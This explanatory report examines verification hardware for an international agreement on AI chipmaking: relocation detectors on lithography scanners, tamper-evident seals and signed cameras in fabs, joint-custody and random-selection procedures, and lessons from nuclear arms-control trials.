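A sensor in the machine detects the kind of movement or shaking that lifting and transporting it would cause, and the machine's controls then lock. The sensor has to work without mains power because the machine is unplugged during a move. To get the controls unlocked, the owner has to contact the manufacturer, which can first check where the machine is and whether the move was allowed.

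Unlike a seal, a relocation detector stops the machine, and the manufacturer rather than an international inspector decides what happens next. Buyers accept this because they want the machine. Fabs already depend on scanner manufacturers in a similar way for parts and repairs.

The detector can't distinguish theft from other causes of movement, so an earthquake, a collision with a forklift or a short move across the same workshop could also lock the machine. Figures on how often this happens, or on how many owners have defeated a detector, are hard to find, and manufacturers have little reason to publish them. Some owners may have succeeded, since they have the machine to themselves for years and can reach the electronics that the lock relies on.

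Unwanted stops would cost much more in a fab than in most workshops. Many advanced fabs are in Taiwan and Japan, where earthquakes are common, and a single earthquake could lock every scanner in a building. If 20 scanners locked and the manufacturer could release four a day, the last four would be idle for five days, and the fab would lose 60 scanner-days in total. Some of that time would be lost anyway, because engineers would have to check the scanners after a strong earthquake. But a fab would still have good reason to reject a lock it could not release itself.

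A lock would also give the manufacturer's government great power over the host. If the MATCH Act stopped ASML from servicing scanners in China, a Chinese fab might have nobody to unlock a machine that locked by mistake. Chinese fabs would therefore probably see the detector as a way to shut them down.

A relocation detector would also do little about the more likely ways of cheating. A complete EUV scanner is already very hard to move without ASML. A host could remove a scanner's modules one at a time without moving the frame, so a detector mounted on the frame would register nothing unusual. The detector would be more useful on a DUV scanner, or on a large module that should stay still for years, such as the laser or the projection optics.

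For an agreement, keeping the sensor and leaving out the lock would make more sense. The device would record the time and strength of each movement, and the inspector could compare the record with the host's declarations and earthquake reports. If every scanner in the building moved at 3:12 in the morning, the cause would be obvious, but if only one moved, the inspector would have a reason to visit. The fab could keep working in the meantime.

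## How can an inspector trust a device left in the host's fab?

An inspector can't fully trust a device that has spent months in the host's building. Tamper-indicating enclosures, signed data and random checks can make it hard for the host to alter the device unnoticed. The IAEA's cameras already have such enclosures and sign their pictures. Procedures that would also satisfy a suspicious host have had only partial trials, mostly in exercises on dismantling nuclear weapons. Most of the devices that researchers have proposed since 2025 for checking compliance with AI agreements are still designs.

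### Who handles the device last?

Suppose an inspector brings a camera to a fab, and the host wants to take it apart before it goes into the cleanroom, in case it contains a hidden microphone or radio. Hosts typically do this in private, so the host could alter the camera before returning it. If the inspector then takes it apart to look for changes, the host can no longer rely on its own check, because the inspector could have added something. Repeating the checks doesn't help, because whoever handled the camera last could have altered it.

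*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains that certification (assuring the host that the device won't leak secrets) and authentication (assuring the inspector that its data are true) are each fairly easy alone but hard to achieve together, because each side usually wants to be the last to have access to the device. The host has the advantage because the device is in its own building, behind its own guards. The host also insists on total confidence, while the inspector settles for "appropriate" confidence.

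According to MacArthur and colleagues, some balance is restored because either side can veto a design and because most treaties are reciprocal, so a host that abuses its position can expect the same treatment when its own inspectors go abroad. Reciprocity would be weaker for scanners. ASML's list shows no EUV machines in China, so Chinese inspectors could visit EUV fabs abroad while China opened only DUV fabs in return.

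### One picture from lens to reviewer

When a camera on a cleanroom wall takes a picture of an exit, the electronics behind its sensor turn the picture into a file. Anyone who could reach those electronics could feed in a different picture, so the protection has to start there.

The camera needs a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing that shows damage anywhere on its surface, because somebody could bypass a seal on the lid by drilling through the side. Smartt and Gastelum describe two tamper-indicating features of the IAEA's DCM-C5 camera. Its aluminium is anodised, which gives it an oxide layer with a different texture from the metal underneath, so a cut should be visible. Optical fibres also run through the walls, and cutting one stops the light in it.

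The electronics can record a cut fibre immediately but, unlike the anodised surface, they need power. The surface is useful only if an inspector examines all of it, including the back, so the camera's bracket should let the inspector turn the camera round. Ordinary work can scratch the surface, so the inspector needs photographs from the day of installation to tell old scratches from new ones.

A chip inside the enclosure holds a private key, a long secret number that the camera uses to sign its pictures. Designers can make the chip erase this key if the enclosure detects that it has been opened, so an intruder is left with a camera that can't sign pictures. Sandia's prototype SecuritySeal derives its key from tiny manufacturing defects in a film. Lifting or sliding the film changes its electrical resistance and therefore the key, according to the trade website CBRNE Central. The seal then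 can't give a digital reader the correct response.

The camera adds a serial number and the time to each picture file. It then calculates a digest, a short number that depends on every part of the file, and uses the private key to turn the digest into a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The inspector records the public key when installing the camera.

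Digital cameras in arms control normally add a message authentication code instead, according to Weeks and colleagues. The same secret key produces and checks this code, so an inspector who can check a picture could also forge one. If the inspector presented a picture of an undeclared crate, the host could claim the inspector had forged it. A digital signature would be more convincing to an agreement's other parties, as long as only the camera holds the private key.

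The storage unit, which has backup power, sends a copy of the signed file to the inspector and keeps the original in case the copy is lost or damaged. Encryption protects the pictures from competitors in transit, but it could also prevent the host from checking what the camera sends. The simplest solution is to withhold the signing key from the host but let it read every picture, since it already knows what happens in its own fab. However, the host would then learn exactly what the camera misses.

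The host could also monitor the inspector's connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for data centres. A passive splitter in an optical fibre diverts part of the light to the host, which can then check every message the inspector receives. Optical isolators stop the host from interfering with the connection. Neither component contains a processor that somebody could reprogram.

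### How a signature exposes a changed or missing picture

The inspector's software checks each picture's signature, number and time before anyone looks at it. In this example, the camera should take a picture every ten minutes.

| Number | Time | Signature | What the inspector can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,012 | 02:00 | Valid | Nobody has changed the file since the camera signed it |
| 5,013 | 02:10 | Invalid | The file has changed, through tampering or a transmission error |
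| 5,015 | 02:30 | Valid | Picture 5,014 is missing |
| 5,016 | 03:40 | Valid | The camera missed six scheduled pictures |

Suppose the host edits a crate out of picture 5,013. The altered file has a different digest, and the host can't calculate a new signature without the private key. Copying the signature from picture 5,012 wouldn't help, because it matches only that picture's digest. To rule out a transmission error, the inspector can ask for the original from the storage unit and check its signature.

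The host has also deleted picture 5,014. It can't close the gap by renumbering the next picture, because the number is part of the signed file. The inspector needs times as well as numbers. In the last line, no number is missing between 5,015 and 5,016, but 70 minutes passed, so the camera was probably off or faulty. A camera that takes pictures only when something moves could have such a gap in normal operation, so it should also take pictures at fixed times to show that it is still working.

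If the host withholds every picture after number 5,016, the inspector will see no gap in the numbering. Harack and colleagues describe "liveness pings", cryptographic questions that a verifier sends to a device every few seconds. If a camera had to answer them, the inspector would notice within seconds if it stopped. But the pings require a permanent connection, and they prove little if somebody has copied the camera's key.

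Guessing a key is practically impossible. A 128-bit key, the length Weeks and colleagues used in one of their devices, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Trying them all at a trillion per second would take about ten billion billion years. Anyone trying to deceive the inspector would therefore look for another weakness, such as in the enclosure or the scene in front of the camera.

### What a signature cannot prove

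A signature shows that a file has not changed since the camera signed it, but not that the scene was genuine. If somebody put a photograph of an empty corridor in front of the lens, the camera would still sign the resulting picture. It would also sign the wrong time if its clock were faulty. A second camera at a different angle makes a false scene harder to stage, and an inspector who visits without notice can compare the latest pictures with the room.

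A signature can't force the host to hand over the pictures either. Iran, for example, kept the recordings from the IAEA's cameras. A design by Cankaya and colleagues for data centres might partly solve this. Their device sends the inspector only digests of the data centre's traffic, and the host keeps the data. The inspector can later ask for some of the data, which a separate, secure facility compares with the digests.

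A fab camera could work in a similar way. The inspector would receive only a 32-byte digest of each picture, which at 144 pictures a day is less than five kilobytes, and would see nothing of the fab. After an unexplained opening, the host would be required to produce the pictures from that night. It could refuse, but it could not substitute different pictures because their digests would not match.

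### Joint design and random choice

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way for both sides to trust the same device. The two sides design it together. The host then certifies several identical copies, and the inspector chooses one at random for use and one or more others to take apart at home. The remaining copies are stored under joint seal as spares. Both sides test the chosen device together before it is used. The host is the last to examine every copy privately, but it can't know which one the inspector will install.

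Suppose there are ten identical cameras, and the inspector installs one and takes three others apart. If the host has secretly altered one of the ten, there is a 10% chance that the inspector installs it and a 30% chance that the inspector finds it among the three. Altering two gives the host its best chance of getting an altered camera installed without being discovered, about 13%, but raises the chance of discovery to 53%. These figures assume that the inspector always recognises an altered camera when taking it apart.

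The inspector is less likely to catch the host if the host needs only one altered device. The plan to seal three joints on every EUV scanner requires 942 seals. If the parties made 1,000 and took apart 58 chosen at random, they would have a 45% chance of finding at least one altered seal if there were ten, but only about a 6% chance if there were one. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that random inspection of AI chips can be effective against a scheme that requires many altered devices, but not against one that requires a single device. The inspector should therefore also draw lots to decide which seal goes on which joint, so that the host can't choose where an altered seal goes.

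The host needs protection too, because the inspector might have supplied devices with hidden functions. The host could take apart a random sample of them. If neither side trusts the other to draw lots fairly, they can use what Cankaya and colleagues call a coin-flip protocol. With ten cameras numbered 0 to 9, each side commits to a secret digit, for instance in a sealed envelope, and they open the envelopes together. The last digit of the sum determines which camera they install, so if the host wrote 7 and the inspector wrote 8, the sum is 15 and they install camera 5. Neither side can steer the result because neither knows the other's digit when it commits to its own.

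Taking a device apart is useful only if the inspector understands what is inside. MacArthur and colleagues would ban "black boxes", parts that one side does not fully understand. They recommend simple, modular devices with as few functions as possible, and enough documentation for an independent party to build a copy. Most of these principles also help the host. A device with fewer parts, for example, has fewer places to hide a transmitter. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* similarly requires both sides to confirm that equipment meets an agreed specification and can perform only agreed tasks.

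Their principle that equipment should hold no sensitive information when it is switched off is hard to apply to a surveillance camera, which has to keep its pictures through a power failure. In a fab, the camera could store its pictures on a removable memory unit that stays behind when the inspector takes the camera away. Masking part of the view would also reduce what the memory contains.

Chips are the hardest parts of a device to check. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to image an advanced chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. Checking older, single-layer chips with larger features is feasible, so a camera's signing chip should use the oldest and simplest design that can do the job. Being able to check the chip matters more in a fab than in a nuclear plant, because a host that makes chips could probably make a convincing copy.

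### Custody after installation

MacArthur and colleagues designed their procedure for a measuring device that the parties use during a visit, but the host would have unsupervised access to a fab camera for years. The random checks would have to continue throughout that time. At some visits, the inspector could replace a randomly chosen camera with one of the jointly sealed spares and take the old one apart abroad.

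According to Weeks and colleagues, inspectors would disregard all data from the equipment at the host's site if an off-site check revealed tampering. In a fab, this could mean discarding months of pictures that had seemed good. Tampering could invalidate up to three years of pictures if the inspector checked a camera every three years, but no more than one year of pictures if the checks were yearly.

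Joint custody protects the spares between visits. Each side puts its own seal on the cabinet, so neither can open it without breaking the other's seal. The cabinet itself can also be made to show signs of tampering. Smartt and Gastelum describe IAEA equipment cabinets with a powder-based paint that makes repairs easier to see.

The two sides can also share equipment while it is working. A scanner already has interlocks and a pulse counter, and using their signals would avoid bringing more devices into the cleanroom. A splitter near the sensor could send the same signal to the host's computer and the inspector's recorder, so neither side could change the other's copy. Because the host owns the sensors, their signals could only supplement other evidence.

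Joint tests should be easier in a fab than in a weapons plant. MacArthur and colleagues note that testing a warhead detector properly requires kilograms of plutonium or similar material, in a building that the host controls. An inspector could test a fab camera by holding a randomly chosen number up to the lens and checking that the right picture arrives. The inspector could test an electronic seal by opening its loop at several random times and checking its record.

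All this assumes that both sides want the agreement to work. MacArthur and colleagues explicitly exclude the case in which one side does not, but an AI agreement would have to allow for it.

### What arms control trials found

Researchers had worked on authentication and certification for about 30 years by 2018, according to *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018). Joint design has had partial trials, including AVNG, a prototype for measuring plutonium that grew out of work by the United States, Russia and the IAEA. Its developers demonstrated it in 2009. MacArthur and colleagues consider it only a partial demonstration and say the practical side of random selection is "not well understood".

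Norway and the United Kingdom ran the most thorough public trials, in a joint effort that began in 2007. In exercises in 2008, 2009 and 2010, one country played a nuclear-armed host and the other an inspector. Hoibraten (2011) lists what the inspectors used during a monitoring visit, including tags, seals and photographs of both. The surveillance cameras were only notional, so that exercise did not test whether inspectors could trust a camera's pictures.

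In the 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a site at the Atomic Weapons Establishment in Britain. For security reasons, the hosts would not provide building plans or explain how the weapons containers were made. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors therefore could not judge whether their seals would work or whether the host could fool their radiation detector. Inspectors in a fab could face the same problem because a scanner's drawings belong to its manufacturer, which might refuse to release them even if the host agreed.

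The two countries also jointly built a device that measures the radiation from a plutonium sample and reports only whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above an agreed threshold, without revealing the exact composition. In 2012 they tested it on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, then modified it to improve its accuracy. In 2014 they tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised standard samples. They wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in one closer to machine code, to find out which was easier to authenticate.

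The device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but in 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom still described it as a research tool that would be hard to use in the field. They called authenticating equipment and keeping it in custody afterwards "elaborate and time-consuming". A device that reports only yes or no is also simpler than a camera, which collects far more than the inspector needs.

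The two countries also warn inspectors not to mistake trust in the host for confidence in the evidence. In a fab, an inspector who had met the same helpful engineers every month for years could easily examine the seals less carefully.

The international dismantlement exercise of November 2011 tested a way to authenticate video. Weeks and colleagues had to use analogue cameras, whose pictures can't carry a normal cryptographic signature, so they placed a clock in the camera's view. Its lights showed the time and a code calculated from the time and a secret key. An old recording would show an old time, and a jump in the times would reveal missing frames.

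The method was awkward in practice. The clock had to be so far from the cameras that the software had trouble detecting which lights were on. The designers had also narrowed the beam to a circle 46 centimetres wide at 4.6 metres, so that the host could not film the clock with another camera and add it to a false scene. As a result, even a slight movement of the clock shifted the beam a long way across the room.

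Once the host had certified the clock, nobody could connect a computer to it without voiding the certification, so staff had to type the secret key into a database by hand. This risked typing errors and exposed the key. Weeks and colleagues recommend digital cameras wherever possible, and a fab would have no reason to use analogue ones. A fab camera could show its public key on a small screen, so the inspector could copy it without connecting anything. It would not matter if the host saw the key, since a public key is not secret.

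### What an intact seal is worth

Independent testers have defeated many kinds of seal. Smartt and Gastelum add that newer technologies could give attackers an advantage over inspectors. An inspector should therefore treat an intact seal as evidence, but not proof, that nobody opened the closure.

The parties can have outsiders attack a seal before adopting it, and again every few years. For verification technology in general, Harack and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying anyone who finds an important flaw. A dishonest host could also learn how the device works from the published designs, but a state that helped to design it would know that already. The inspector can still keep some things secret, such as the dates of visits and which seals will go to a laboratory.

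The agreement should also let inspectors replace a device model without a new treaty if testers defeat it. A seal that is secure when the parties sign may be weak ten years later. The parties could approve two or three models at the start and keep spares of each, so that a weakness in one would not leave every scanner unprotected.

Combining different devices helps against both skilled attackers and accidental failures. A second seal of the same model would add much less protection, because a method that defeated the first would probably defeat the second. For the most important joints, such as those on the projection optics, inspectors should occasionally have the cover opened and look inside even if the seal appears intact.

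### Tamper-evident enclosures for AI hardware

Researchers working on AI agreements face a similar problem with AI chips, which also stay with an owner who might want to alter them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each chip in a secure enclosure with an additional processor that verifies how the owner uses the chip. According to the related report *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), verification requires only that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Guaranteeing how a chip will behave in future would also require the enclosure to disable the chip permanently when somebody tampered with it, but for a scanner, evidence of tampering would be enough.

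Evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody checks for it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Harack et al., 2025) points out that inspectors would have to make random visits to look for tampering unless the hardware were fully tamper-proof. The paper regards even tamper evidence as very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend enough time and money.

Other designs therefore rely less on the enclosure. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* starts with guards, access controls and wiring inspections, and does not use seals or signing keys as the only defence against tampering. A related forum post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, calls for tests to identify the typical causes of false alarms, and for an investigation procedure, agreed by both sides in advance, that attributes each alarm to a technical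 error or to malice.

The design by Cankaya and colleagues has no processor that both sides would have to trust. Each side can supply its own components, and the other side monitors what those components send. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but as of April 2026 they had published only a specification. They also assume that somebody monitors the building to make sure no cable bypasses the device. Seals and cameras could do part of that monitoring, so the design would not replace them.

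Work on the enclosures themselves is at an early stage. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) examines a way to detect tampering by sending radio waves through a computer's housing and checking for changes in how they travel. According to the paper, a determined attacker might simulate the housing to learn how the detector would react. The radio signal also has to reach every part of the interior. Such a detector would be unwelcome inside a scanner but might protect the cabinet that holds the inspector's electronics.

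Some developers are more confident. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, presented a tamper-detection method for valuable computing hardware as ready for immediate use. TamperSec, a company developing enclosures for AI hardware, claims in a job advertisement posted by jonathan h that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to chips. The advertisement also sought engineers to design and build prototypes. Neither claim is supported by published results from independent attempts to defeat the technology. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they examined would need years of research and development.

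An enclosure for a scanner's camera should be easier to build than one for an AI chip. The chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat and needs fast connections to other chips, so its enclosure has to let out a lot of heat and data without giving an attacker a way in. A camera needs only a window, a power cable and one data line, and its ten watts of heat can escape through a closed metal wall. The IAEA already uses such cameras, but they would need new tests against an attacker with a chipmaker's tools.
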